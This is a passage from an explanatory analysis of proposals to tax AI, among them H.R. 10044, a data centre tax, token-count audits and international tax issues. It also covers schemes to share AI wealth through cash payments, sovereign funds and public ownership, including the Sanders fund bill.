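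Experts also disagree about whether a country could raise taxes on capital without others doing the same. In Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*, the economist Spencer Bastani says that a large increase would need worldwide coordination, which he doesn't expect. Bret Bogenschneider, an accounting professor, thinks countries could act alone, because companies that reinvest can deduct the cost and owe little tax. He notes that countries with high taxes already have much of the world's economic activity. That evidence may be less reassuring once factories no longer need their skilled workers.

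### Slowing AI down or raising money

Some supporters of AI taxes want to protect jobs, and others want to raise revenue. Gordon and Patel, of the Tax Policy Center in Washington, point out that one tax can't do much of both, because a tax that greatly reduces the use of AI leaves little to tax.

The $20,000 AI service saves the employer $87,650 a year, so only a tax above that amount would protect the worker's job, and such a tax would collect nothing from this employer. Xavier Oberson, a law professor in Geneva, has proposed taxing companies on an imputed salary for the technology that replaces a worker. If the tax were the full $28,470 that the worker and employer used to pay, the government would lose no revenue. But the employer would still save $59,180 by switching, so the worker would still lose the job.

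Across the economy, the result depends on how many decisions about using AI are close. Suppose customers spend $500 billion a year on AI services and the government adds a 50% tax. If use falls by 10%, the tax raises $225 billion and does little to slow AI. If use falls by 60%, the tax raises $100 billion. Even the larger sum is less than half of the roughly $500 billion the federal government would lose each year in RAND's worst scenario.

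Each of the leading proposals has drawbacks. A compute tax on training discourages developers from improving their models, and it collects less as training becomes more efficient. A token tax falls on productive and wasteful uses alike. A tax on windfall profits would avoid discouraging investment, because it takes money that companies didn't need to invest, but Gordon and Patel warn that such profits are hard to identify and might not produce revenue for years.

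Gordon and Patel would instead tax capital income more effectively, for example by raising the rates on corporate profits and capital gains. They would also consider ending the US rule that cancels the tax on an asset's past gains when its owner dies. In the scenario where AI costs many people their jobs and the gains go to people at the top, taxing those gains at ordinary income rates would bring federal debt below its present share of GDP. Albrecht's warning about wages applies to some of these measures, but much less to ending the rule on inherited assets.

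A government that wants to slow AI and replace lost revenue should probably use two policies. Tradable chip permits could limit the growth of compute directly, and a broad tax could raise money regardless of how much companies use AI.

### Where Gates, Amodei, Yang and OpenAI stand

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates proposed a robot tax in 2017 to slow automation and replace the tax revenue lost when jobs disappear, so his proposal faces the conflict that Gordon and Patel describe. His argument also differs from that of Rebelo and colleagues, because automation raises total tax revenue in their model and there is no shortfall to cover.

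Dario Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level office jobs within five years. His company, Anthropic, envisages a tax on tokens sold to final users, and possibly taxes on compute and other hardware if AI systems become major consumers of resources. This is close to Korinek and Lockwood's two stages. Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's economic advisory council, but the company had no say in their analysis.

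A compute tax would do more to slow AI than to replace the revenue from taxing wages. Andrew Yang, a former American presidential candidate, supports one, and the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson calls it a sensible way to slow automation. Korinek expects it to raise only "a little bit of money".

OpenAI's April 2026 plan would have the government own part of AI companies and other firms that use AI, so the public would share in their profits through ownership as well as taxes.

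## Collecting a tax on AI labour from companies

To tax AI labour, a government has to decide which company owes the tax and base it on an amount that officials can check. The main attempt in Congress is H.R. 10044, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which has not become law. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it with Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs on 6 August 2026 (official record: U.S. Congress, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, 2026).

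### Who would pay under H.R. 10044

The bill would put an excise tax (a tax on one kind of product or activity) on companies that develop, modify or sell access to large AI models. Each company would pay the larger of two amounts every year, according to PolicyRisk's online summary, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. While unemployment is 5% or less, the first is 2% of the market value of the tokens its models process. The second is 3% of its revenue from AI services, including sales to related companies. Some research and non-profit uses would be exempt, and the tax would start a year after the bill became law.

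A company with $40 billion in AI revenue and tokens worth $50 billion would owe $1.2 billion, because 3% of its revenue ($1.2 billion) is more than 2% of its tokens' value ($1.0 billion). The token amount is larger only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue, which could happen if the company gave away much of its service. If its tokens were worth $80 billion, the company would owe $1.6 billion. Casar told the New York Times, in an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, that the rule stops companies from gaming the tax by quickly changing the definition of a token.

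Both rates rise by a formula once unemployment passes 5%. The bill uses U-4, which, unlike the headline rate, counts people who want a job but have stopped looking because they think there is none for them. It would therefore leave out fewer displaced workers. For illustration, if higher unemployment doubled both rates, the company in the example would owe $2.4 billion, because the other rate would produce only $2.0 billion. An ordinary recession would also raise the rates, just when AI companies' customers were cutting back. The Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax only in an extraordinary national emergency.

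### How the rate compares with payroll tax

When an employer automates a job, it saves the payroll tax on that job. Casar (2026), in *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, calls this saving "functionally a tax break" and wants an AI tax to start removing it.

A 3% tax would remove very little of it. In the earlier example, the worker earning $100,000 and the employer together paid $15,300 in payroll tax. The bill would collect $600 on the $20,000 AI service that replaced the worker. Collecting the full $15,300 would require a 76.5% tax rate.

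The total would also be small. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion in late November and Anthropic's was $30 billion in April, and 3% of the combined amount is $2.4 billion. The Congressional Budget Office expects payroll taxes to raise $1.8 trillion in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026).

Supporters reply that the tax would raise more as job losses grew. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University quoted in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), says it will raise little if predictions of mass job losses are wrong. But it could also raise little if those predictions are right and AI becomes cheap. If competition cut the price of the AI service from $20,000 to $2,000, the worker would still be out of a job, but the tax would fall from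 $600 to $60. The rate would have to rise tenfold to raise the same amount.

The best argument for taxing revenue is that the tax raises money before AI companies make a profit. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI are unprofitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. When AI replaces a worker, payroll tax on that worker stops immediately, but the company that sold the AI might not report a profit for years. Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, would owe the tax, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from model use, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports.

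### Taxing data centres instead

Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon would collect the tax from companies that operate data centres. He released draft legislation on 23 October, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). An August white paper, the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), had proposed taxing operators' receipts from American data centres at a "low single-digit rate". The draft doesn't set the rate, but it would be higher for data centres used by the largest cloud companies, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona has proposed a rate of 10%.

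This tax would be easier to administer than one on tokens, because a data centre is hard to hide and its operator already bills customers. It would also be less precise, since a data centre that stores hospital records would pay at the same rate as one that runs AI bookkeepers. The white paper's proposal would exempt internet infrastructure, small company IT departments and small local operators. All but the largest operators would also pay less on older sites. For example, if $1 million of a data centre's equipment dated from 2023 and $4 million from 2025, the tax would fall by 20%.

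If Congress passed both taxes, some money would be taxed twice. Suppose a laboratory earns $100 from customers and spends $60 of it on rented computing power. If both taxes were 3%, the laboratory would owe $3 and its cloud company $1.80, a total of $4.80. Economists call this pyramiding, and it gives companies a reason to merge with their suppliers.

Other bills tax different things. CBS News reports in *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* that Senator Mark Kelly's bill would combine an AI usage tax with a 5% tax on digital advertising revenue and a 50% tax on excess profits. Representative Andrea Salinas would charge data centres one cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity and expects this to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. For an H100 that uses 1.4 kilowatts all year, including its share of servers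 and cooling, the electricity tax would be about $120. If the chip rents for $3 an hour, a 3% tax on receipts would be nearly $790. Operators could reduce the electricity tax by buying more efficient chips.

States can act too, but many still subsidise data centres. In June, a Virginia Senate committee proposed a fee on data centres' diesel generators while keeping a sales tax exemption worth nearly $2 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026).

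### How a small tax on receipts can take most of a profit

A tax on receipts takes the same share of sales from every company, whatever its profit. If the tax rate is *t* and profit is a share *m* of sales, the tax takes *t*/*m* of the profit.

| Profit as a share of sales | Taken by a 3% tax | Taken by a 10% tax |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 150% of profit | 500% of profit |
| 5% | 60% | 200% |
| 15% | 20% | 67% |
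| 30% | 10% | 33% |

A company with no profit also has to pay. If the company with $40 billion in AI revenue were losing $5 billion a year, H.R. 10044 would increase its loss to $6.2 billion.

*Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100* (Michel, 2026) estimates the effect of a 3% tax on a model data centre that cost $1 billion, earns $220 million a year and keeps 15% of that as profit before tax. The tax would cost it $6.6 million a year, a fifth of its profit. Federal, state and local taxes already take from 24% of profit in Charlotte, North Carolina, to 80% in Santa Clara County, California, so the new tax would bring the Santa Clara total to 100%. If the profit margin were 10%, taxes would exceed profit in four of the 12 places studied.

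The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the data centre can't raise its prices. Raising them by about 3.1% would cover the tax, and customers might well accept that while computing power is scarce. The Santa Clara figure is also high mostly because of local property and electricity taxes. If companies could deduct the new tax from their taxable profit, as they usually can with excise taxes, it would cost the model data centre about 16% of its profit instead of 20%.

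Michel's point about who pays is harder to answer. Wyden's staff expect the tax to fall mainly on the largest cloud companies, but if those are also the most profitable, they will lose a smaller share of their profits than less profitable rivals will. A higher rate for the largest companies, as in the October draft, would partly correct this.

### Prospects in the new Congress

Neither H.R. 10044 nor Wyden's draft is likely to pass unchanged before the present Congress ends in January 2027, since that would take a rush in its last weeks. If they don't pass, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress. The sponsors' party will be much stronger there, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Wyden will also chair the Senate committee that writes tax law.

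Most Senate bills need 60 votes, so Democrats would need four Republicans. A special budget procedure lets tax bills pass with a simple majority, but President Trump could still veto them. Mayer Brown thinks data centre taxes are unlikely to pass as a separate bill and more likely to be added to one that Congress has to pass. That could be a bill to fund the highway programme, which needs over $100 billion in new revenue, or one to raise the federal debt limit, which Congress must do in the second half of 2027.

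Removing tax breaks seems more likely than adding a new tax. Wyden's draft would deny data centres four tax breaks, including the immediate write-off of equipment and the research credit, according to the Cato Institute. *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm Akin, notes that two Republican senators have their own bills against data centre incentives. Voters also backed limits on data centres in 52 of the 53 local ballot measures decided by mid-November.

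Senator Mark Warner's bill to end the immediate write-off for AI data centres would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, according to Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*. The extra revenue would not last, because companies could still deduct the same costs later. The Treasury would collect $6.9 billion more in 2027 but $1.1 billion less in 2036.

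H.R. 10044 would be harder to pass than these measures. It would create both a new tax and a new federal jobs agency, and as of late August all its sponsors were Democrats.

### What counts as a token

Companies could easily reduce what they owe under a fixed tax per token by making tokens longer whenever they build a new model. Lawmakers could also easily set the rate far too high. Bloomberg Government reports that Tom Steyer, as a candidate for governor of California, proposed charging large companies "a fraction of a cent" per unit of data. If a model costs $10 per million tokens, a tax of even a tenth of a cent per token would be $1,000 per million, a hundred times the price.

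H.R. 10044 avoids much of this problem by taxing the tokens' market value. If a company makes its tokens twice as long, it processes half as many, but each is worth twice as much, so the tax stays the same. Officials would still need to establish that value. A public price list makes this easy, but a model built into a phone or an office software subscription has no separate price. In May, Casar originally proposed measuring tokens and the underlying computing power. The bill replaces computing power with revenue, which tax officials already know how to audit.

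### Checking the count

Irwin and colleagues propose checking token counts in three stages. The tax would be a percentage added to the price of tokens, so a 10% tax on a $1 charge would raise 10 cents. The cloud company that runs the model would verify the count for the government.

In the first stage, tax officials compare the developer's report with the cloud company's own record of the tokens. This is called a black-box audit because nobody outside the developer looks inside the model. If the check fails, the second stage applies a standard count for that type of model, with separate figures for different languages. The third stage is a white-box audit, in which the developer must show outside auditors how the model generated its tokens.

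The second stage taxes a model's standard token use instead of the use its developer reports. Suppose a model normally uses 1,000 tokens per request, but its developer reports 2 billion requests at only 600 tokens each. At $10 per million tokens, the reported use is worth $12 million and the standard use $20 million, so a 10% tax would bring in $2.0 million instead of $1.2 million. The developer no longer gains by reporting too few tokens per request, but a developer whose model really does give short answers pays too much.

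Only the third stage would work today, because researchers have not solved the technical problems in the other two. A developer could divide the same text into fewer tokens, substitute a cheaper model for the one it declared, or leave out the hidden tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. White-box audits would catch more of this, but they expose trade secrets, so Irwin and colleagues keep them as a last resort.

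The cloud company may also be biased, since Google would be checking its own Gemini models and Amazon would be checking Anthropic, in which it is a major investor. Customers' records would provide a second check. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a public stake in AI companies would require anyone who buys more than $25 million of AI to report the purchase to the tax authorities, according to The Online Citizen's *Sanders introduces bill for 50% tax on largest AI firms* (2026). Auditors could then compare sellers' reported revenue with buyers' reported spending, without counting tokens.

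A more basic limit is the scheme's exemption for sales between businesses, which is meant to avoid taxing an input to production. An employer who buys the $20,000 AI service would therefore pay no token tax. If businesses bought 80% of $100 billion in AI services, a 10% tax would raise $2 billion instead of $10 billion, and the United States has no national consumption tax that would apply to the final products instead. The exemption also conflicts with the paper's aim of taxing human and automated work equally heavily, since most automated work would be exempt. H.R. 10044 covers sales to businesses and so taxes most AI labour, but this means taxing an input to production.

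### Companies that run their own models

An insurer that runs an open-weight model on its own chips buys nothing from an AI company, so there is no sale to tax and no cloud company to check the count. According to Casar's office, the insurer itself would owe the tax under H.R. 10044 if it used the model to reduce workforce costs.

That condition would be hard to prove. A company that dismissed 100 clerks the week after installing the model would be an easy case, but one that stopped hiring, or said that the model helped its existing clerks work faster, could argue that it owed nothing. A tax on all large-scale use would be simpler to enforce, although it would also cover companies that used AI without cutting any jobs.

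Officials could estimate the value of the model's work from what it costs to run. If the insurer uses 64 H100s at $3 an hour each, the model costs about $1.7 million a year to run. Adding a 25% profit margin gives $2.1 million, and a 3% tax on that would be $63,000. A hundred clerks earning $100,000 each would have generated $1.53 million in payroll tax.

Officials could collect even the $63,000 only if they knew that the insurer had the chips. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international registry of advanced chips, along with hardware that can prove how it is being used. A registry would give tax officials a list of owners to visit, but 64 chips fit in eight servers, and taxing all owners of that size would require thousands of small audits. At 3%, few companies would run a model themselves just to avoid the tax, but more would if the rate rose sharply with unemployment.

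It is less clear whether the tax would cover a developer's own use of its model. PolicyRisk says the bill's token measure covers tokens a company processes, while Casar's office says it covers tokens a company sells. A developer that used its model to replace its own programmers would owe tax on the value of that work only under PolicyRisk's reading.

### Sales within a group

Companies with the same owner can charge each other whatever price suits them. If an AI developer sells $50 billion worth of tokens to a sister company for only $10 billion, 3% of its revenue is $300 million, while 2% of the tokens' market value is $1.0 billion. Under H.R. 10044, it would owe the larger amount. The token measure is therefore most useful for sales within a group, where revenue is least reliable.

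Wyden's white paper deals with the same problem by estimating receipts from costs. Officials would add up the year's rent, wages and electricity, a share of the cost of the building and equipment, and a normal profit for the technology industry. The operator would pay tax on this figure or its actual receipts, whichever is larger. For example, if a data centre costs $800 million a year to run and a normal profit is 25% of costs, its minimum taxable receipts would be $1 billion. At a 3% tax rate, the operator would owe $30 million even if it used the whole site for its own AI and sold nothing to outsiders.

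The white paper suggests, as an example threshold, applying this rule to operators with over $25 billion of data centre assets. The rule would also cover any data centre that does more than half its work for a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on such services, so that a large company couldn't avoid the rule by having a smaller one own the building. The 64-chip insurer would be far below both limits.

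### Profits booked in low-tax countries

A tax on profits is easier to escape than one on sales, because a company can move its profits abroad without moving its customers or chips. Companies usually do this by transferring ownership of software or patents to a related company in a low-tax country. A model's parameters are well suited to this because they are extremely valuable and their ownership can be transferred by contract.

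Suppose an American AI company sells $10 billion of services in a European country that taxes profits at 25%. Its real costs are $6 billion, so its profit is $4 billion and it should owe $1 billion in tax. If its local subsidiary pays a related company in a tax haven $3.5 billion to use the model, the local profit shrinks to $500 million and the tax to $125 million. A 3% tax on local sales would bring in $300 million in either case.

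The global minimum tax is meant to make such transfers less profitable. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 that multinational companies with annual revenue above €750 million should pay at least 15% on their profits in each country. If a haven charges nothing, another country can collect the difference, which would be up to $525 million on the $3.5 billion above. But the haven can claim that money first by introducing its own 15% tax, and if it doesn't, the parent company's country generally has the next claim. The country where the customers are would usually get little or nothing.

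The United States never adopted these rules. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the agreement had no force there, and the United States then threatened retaliatory taxes. In January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the main rules that let one country tax profits booked in another. Each country can still apply a 15% minimum tax to profits booked on its own territory. The United States has its own minimum tax on its companies' foreign profits, but that revenue goes to the US government.

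The minimum tax also has a gap that matters for AI. Each country can exempt profit equal to a percentage of local payroll and physical assets, falling to 5% of each by 2033. The exemption was meant to protect real factories, but it also covers data centres with hardly any employees. At the 5% rate, a company with $10 billion of chips and buildings in a low-tax country could earn $500 million a year there without paying any top-up tax.

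### Where the AI is used or where it is hosted

An accountant in Brazil might use an American company's model running on chips in Malaysia. Which country collects the money would depend on whether the tax falls on the model's use, the company or the chips.

| Tax on | Country that collects | Main way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Company profits | Where the company books its profit | Pay a related company in a tax haven to use the model |
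| Data centre receipts | Where the chips are (Malaysia) | Build data centres elsewhere |
| Sales to customers | Where the customer is (Brazil) | Buy through a foreign branch or hide the customer's location |

A tax on hosting would favour the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is located. It would also give companies a reason to build data centres abroad, which Lautz and colleagues consider a serious danger of Wyden's plan. The white paper leaves the treatment of foreign data centres undecided and suggests that America's lead in infrastructure may keep most data centres at home. Under its proposal, data centres in space would owe tax on any services they provided to American customers.

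Irwin and colleagues prefer to tax AI where people use it, so that countries without AI companies or many chips also get revenue. Companies could not avoid this tax by moving their chips, since moving them from Malaysia to Ireland would not change what a Brazilian customer owes. Tax officials also have experience locating customers. The EU already charges VAT on digital services according to the customer's country, which sellers establish from evidence such as billing addresses and bank details. It is harder to establish where a multinational bank uses AI than where a household does, because the bank could buy it through a branch in one country for staff in twenty others.

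Digital services taxes are the closest existing model. Britain charges 2% of the revenue that large technology companies earn from local users of services such as search engines and online marketplaces, and France introduced a similar tax at 3%. Governments created these taxes because companies could earn a lot of revenue in a country while booking little profit there. Most were written before chatbots became popular, so governments would probably have to extend them to cover AI subscriptions.

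The United States sees digital services taxes as discrimination against American companies and has threatened tariffs on countries that keep them. Canada cancelled its tax in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, after Trump broke off trade talks over it. A token tax on American AI would probably meet the same response. If Congress passed H.R. 10044, the US government would find it harder to object in principle to a 3% tax on AI revenue, but it could still object to other countries collecting one.

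Irwin and colleagues suggest that a group of countries introduce the tax together, and point out that the EU adopted its privacy law and the AI Act despite American opposition. AI companies would find it hard to abandon a market of 450 million people. But the EU passed those laws by majority vote. Its tax laws need the agreement of all 27 governments, so Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, could block the tax by itself.

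## Sharing the revenue, or sharing ownership

A government can pay out the money it collects from AI companies as cash, spend it on services, or use it to make citizens part-owners of the machines. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks the main proposals by how much control over capital they give citizens. The table lists them from least control to most.

| Proposal | What citizens receive | How they can influence the companies |
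|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners of AI | Not at all |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash payments | By electing a government that taxes and regulates companies |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends or services from shares the state owns | By electing a government that is also a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | By voting as shareholders |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Shares, and a device attached to some of the machines | By redirecting, stopping or destroying those machines |

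The order does not always hold. A state fund that used its votes aggressively could give citizens more say than they would have as millions of small shareholders, especially if their shares carried no votes.

### Why not just pay cash?

People who receive cash can use it to buy shares or pay off a debt. Trammell and Ho compare the choice between giving people cash and giving them shares to the old argument over whether to give poor families money or food stamps. The case for cash is the same in both, since people usually know best what they need.

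They also give reasons to hand out ownership directly. People used to living on wages might save too little. A large fund can buy into private companies that are closed to small investors, and can vote its shares as a block. Widespread ownership may also protect people other than the owners, because a few very rich people with self-replicating drones could dominate everyone else.

Individual shares spread ownership only if people keep them. Russia gave nearly all its citizens vouchers for state companies in 1992, and many sold them cheaply. A few years later, after insider deals, a small group of businessmen controlled much of Russian industry. A scheme for AI shares would probably have to restrict sales, which would remove much of the freedom that makes cash attractive.

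The main argument for ownership is that it is more secure than a cash payment. A government can stop a payment by changing one law, while a shareholder keeps receiving dividends even if the company moves abroad. But shares are legal rights too, and a government willing to cut off its citizens' income could also cancel their shares or tax the dividends away.

Kill switches are meant for that situation. If robots did all the work, people could no longer strike, but they could switch off some of the machines. Trammell and Ho include the idea mainly to show how far control could go, and admit that it carries immense risks. Hackers or a foreign government might take over the switches. There would also be too few chips for everyone to have their own switch. Earlier figures imply about one H100-equivalent for every 24 Americans at the end of 2025, so groups would have to share a switch and agree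 on when to use it.

### The intelligence curse

The fear that cash payments would not last comes largely from *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), whose argument begins with jobs. Suppose an AI system does a junior analyst's work better than a person and costs $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the person. Companies would stop hiring juniors, then dismiss the ones they have, and later do the same to managers and perhaps executives. Drago and Laine accept that regulation, unions and customers who value personal contact could slow this down.

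If it happens anyway, income goes to whoever owns capital, natural resources and AI. This assumes, as Korinek's model does, that machines can replace people almost completely.

States and companies invest in ordinary people partly because they need them. Schools and hospitals keep the workforce productive, and workers pay taxes. Trammell and Ho add that industrial work brought people together in cities and taught them to read, which made it easier for them to organise strikes and demand the vote.

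Drago and Laine conclude that a state that got its income from AI would have little reason to look after its citizens, and that most of humanity would lose its power, gradually or suddenly. They call this the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" of countries that get their income from oil or minerals. They don't think it is inevitable. They want developers to build AI that assists people, and they want governments to strengthen democratic institutions.

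The last step is the weakest. A government that no longer needs its citizens' work may still face elections, courts and the threat of revolt, and its members may believe they owe people a decent life. But each of these is easier to undermine when citizens can't strike or withhold taxes.

### Oil states and pensioners

Norway is a counterexample, because its democracy has not suffered from its oil wealth. Its oil fund is worth $2.3 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies*, or about $410,000 for each of its 5.6 million people. Norway aims to spend about 3% of the fund on public services each year, roughly $12,000 per person. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and its government still needs its people because most of them work and pay tax.

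Other oil states fit the argument better, though not perfectly. Venezuela held competitive elections for four decades after 1958 while relying largely on oil revenue, and then became authoritarian. Qatar gives its citizens free health care and well-paid state jobs, but almost no say in who governs them. That suggests a milder version of the curse, in which people live comfortably, but only as long as their rulers allow it.

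Alaska has the longest experience of paying citizens from a resource fund. The state has no income tax, and its $91 billion fund has paid residents a dividend since 1982. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, and will be $1,200 in 2026 (Schena, 2026, *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*; findings of a Senate bill). Some of that variation is political, because even in a working democracy the payment competes with everything else in the budget. In 2016 the governor cut it roughly in half to help close a budget gap, and legislators have argued over the amount ever since.

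Trammell and Ho's best evidence against the curse is that essentially every developed country supports large groups whose work it doesn't need, including disabled people and especially the elderly. However, most pensioners worked and paid in for decades, and today's workers expect to be old and vote accordingly. People with severe lifelong disabilities are a closer comparison. Rich countries support them, often meagrely, but the workers who pay for that support still have bargaining power.

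No state in these cases could have done without nearly everyone's work. The cases make it seem unlikely that public support would collapse as soon as wages did, but they are weak evidence about what would happen over several decades. That uncertainty is a good reason to give citizens some ownership while they can still insist on it.

### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most ambitious ownership plan in Congress, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on 18 June 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would impose a one-time 50% tax on AI companies, payable in shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue 100 million new ones to a federal fund. The new shares would have the same mix of share classes as the existing ones, so founders whose shares carry extra votes would also lose half their voting power. If the company later issued a million shares to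 its staff, it would have to issue another million to the fund.

The tax would cover any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train. Officials would adjust the training threshold every year as methods improved. A company with other businesses, such as Google, would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business, and the fund would take half of the AI business only. According to *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill would also cover Nvidia, Tesla and Dell.

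That breadth fits poorly with Sanders's main justification in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, which is that the companies built their models on the writing, art and research of millions of people without paying them. This is a reason to take a share of OpenAI, but a much weaker reason to take half of a company that makes servers or warehouse robots. Much of the training data also came from outside the United States, but the fund would pay only Americans.

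Sanders drew on a research article by the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, they defend a tax paid in shares by citing a 1929 Supreme Court decision that allowed Maryland to collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore its oyster beds. Opponents would surely reply that shares, unlike shells, come with seats on the board.

#### Who would vote the shares

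A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the government's stake. The president would appoint its seven members with the Senate's consent, choosing four from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and three from lists by the Speaker of the House. At most four could belong to the same party. Members would serve five years. They could not own shares in AI companies, and could not work for an AI company in the five years after leaving the commission.

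The commission would appoint as many directors to each company's board as its shares allowed. These directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and solvency, even against the company's financial interests, and nobody could sue them for doing so. Half the votes is just short of a majority, but it would usually be enough to control a company, because some other shareholders don't vote and the rest rarely agree on everything.

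### What 5% of $7 trillion pays

Sanders estimates that the fund's stakes would be worth $7 trillion. Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average value, minus running costs:

0.05 × $7 trillion = $350 billion

$350 billion / 340 million people ≈ $1,030 per person per year.

The "$1,000 a month" in Reason's headline is therefore a mistake, and the article itself describes a yearly payment. Paying everyone $1,000 a month would cost $4.1 trillion a year and empty the fund in less than two years. A fund that paid out 5% a year would need about $82 trillion to cover it. Norway's fund already yields about $1,000 a month for each Norwegian.

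Even the yearly $1,030 isn't guaranteed. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) describes a 5% dividend paid directly to Americans, but the bill only authorises Congress to spend the money. Congress would have to approve the dividend each time, and could also spend the money on health care, education, housing and the environment.

The fund would also have no clear source of cash, because it would own shares, and many AI companies make no profit and pay no dividends. If the companies paid out 1% of their value a year, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $206 per person. Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest it could sell some shares regularly without losing influence. But if it sold 5% of its holdings every year, its stake would shrink from 50% to about 30% in a decade, unless the companies issued new shares. The fund could also borrow against its shares, which would be risky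 if their price fell.

The $7 trillion is based on valuations from before any such tax, and investors would presumably pay less for companies run partly for purposes other than profit. If the shares lost a quarter of their value, the yearly payment would fall to about $770. Existing shareholders would bear the cost of the tax. Someone with $10,000 in the covered companies would lose about $5,000, or nearly five years of payments, and the founders would lose billions.

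A thousand dollars a year wouldn't replace anyone's wages. The stronger argument for the fund is that the payment would grow as more people needed it. If AI took most jobs and the companies became ten times as valuable, the payment would rise to about $10,300 without a new tax. The payment would shrink if AI disappointed investors, but fewer people would then need it.

### Smaller stakes and voluntary promises

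#### OpenAI's public wealth fund

Under OpenAI's April 2026 plan, AI companies would provide part of the public fund's initial money and citizens would receive the returns, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). It makes sense for the fund to invest in businesses that use AI as well as in AI developers, because the businesses using it may make the biggest profits. But the fund's value to citizens would depend mostly on its size, and OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

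Sam Altman has since suggested that OpenAI and its main rivals each hand over 5% of their shares, Prospect reports. Even if every company covered by the Sanders bill did so, the fund would hold $700 billion, and paying out 5% a year would give each person about $100 annually. Altman proposed a larger transfer in 2021, a yearly tax of 2.5% of large companies' value, payable in shares. This would have put half of each company in public hands after about 28 years if the public kept all the shares.

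President Trump also favours voluntary stakes. His administration had already made 30 deals for stakes in companies such as Intel and U.S. Steel, worth $27 billion in total, but Schena points out that no rule directs the income to people harmed by AI. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect AI companies to negotiate voluntary deals in private, giving the government non-voting shares in return for lighter regulation, which they call corruption. Nobody has signed such a deal yet, but a company that gives the government billions of dollars in shares will probably want something back.

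#### Bridgewater's token tax

According to Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater calls for AI tax and public ownership to spread benefits*, the hedge fund Bridgewater proposes a 35% tax on AI use, which it thinks could raise up to $600 billion by 2030, to buy shares in leading AI companies and give them directly to citizens. The plan probably comes from a paper that Greg Jensen, Nir Bar Dea and two colleagues published on 4 August 2026, listed on Bridgewater's *Artificial Intelligence* page. Jensen prefers shares to cash because politicians would have less control over when people get paid, which is a reasonable concern after Alaska's experience.

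If $600 billion is the total by 2030, it would buy each American about $1,760 of shares, earning about $88 a year at a 5% return. If it is the amount for a single year, taxable AI sales would have to reach $1.7 trillion, about 20 times the recent revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Bridgewater would also like to use the tax to lower taxes on workers, which would leave less money for buying shares.

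Bridgewater's plan differs most from the Sanders bill in who pays. AI users pay the tax and existing shareholders sell at the market price, so the founders lose much less and might even gain. HedgeCo.Net's *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI “Token Tax”* (2026) cites critics who ask whether the purchases would amount to more public support for the industry. CEPR, a left-leaning economic research centre in Washington, similarly objects to AI wealth funds in general, because money flowing into AI shares could inflate their price and help billionaires cash out. A fund that bought shares gradually, across the whole stock market, would reduce this problem.

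Anthropic's plan also starts with ownership. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, the plan would introduce capital accounts and wage insurance now and reserve regular cash payments for unprecedented unemployment. Starting the accounts early gives them time to grow, but someone who loses a job next year would get little from them.

#### The Windfall Clause

In 2020, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the Windfall Clause, a binding promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they ever exceeded a set share of world output. Suppose a company promised 20% of any annual profits above 1% of world output, which is about $1.2 trillion. If it made $2 trillion in profit in a year, it would give away $160 billion, about $20 for every person on Earth.

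The promise costs almost nothing to make today, because no company has ever earned profits on that scale. It could also help people outside the United States, whom both Trump's and Sanders's plans leave out, as Windfall Trust's *Brief #12* notes. That matters because AI could destroy jobs in countries that have no AI companies to tax.

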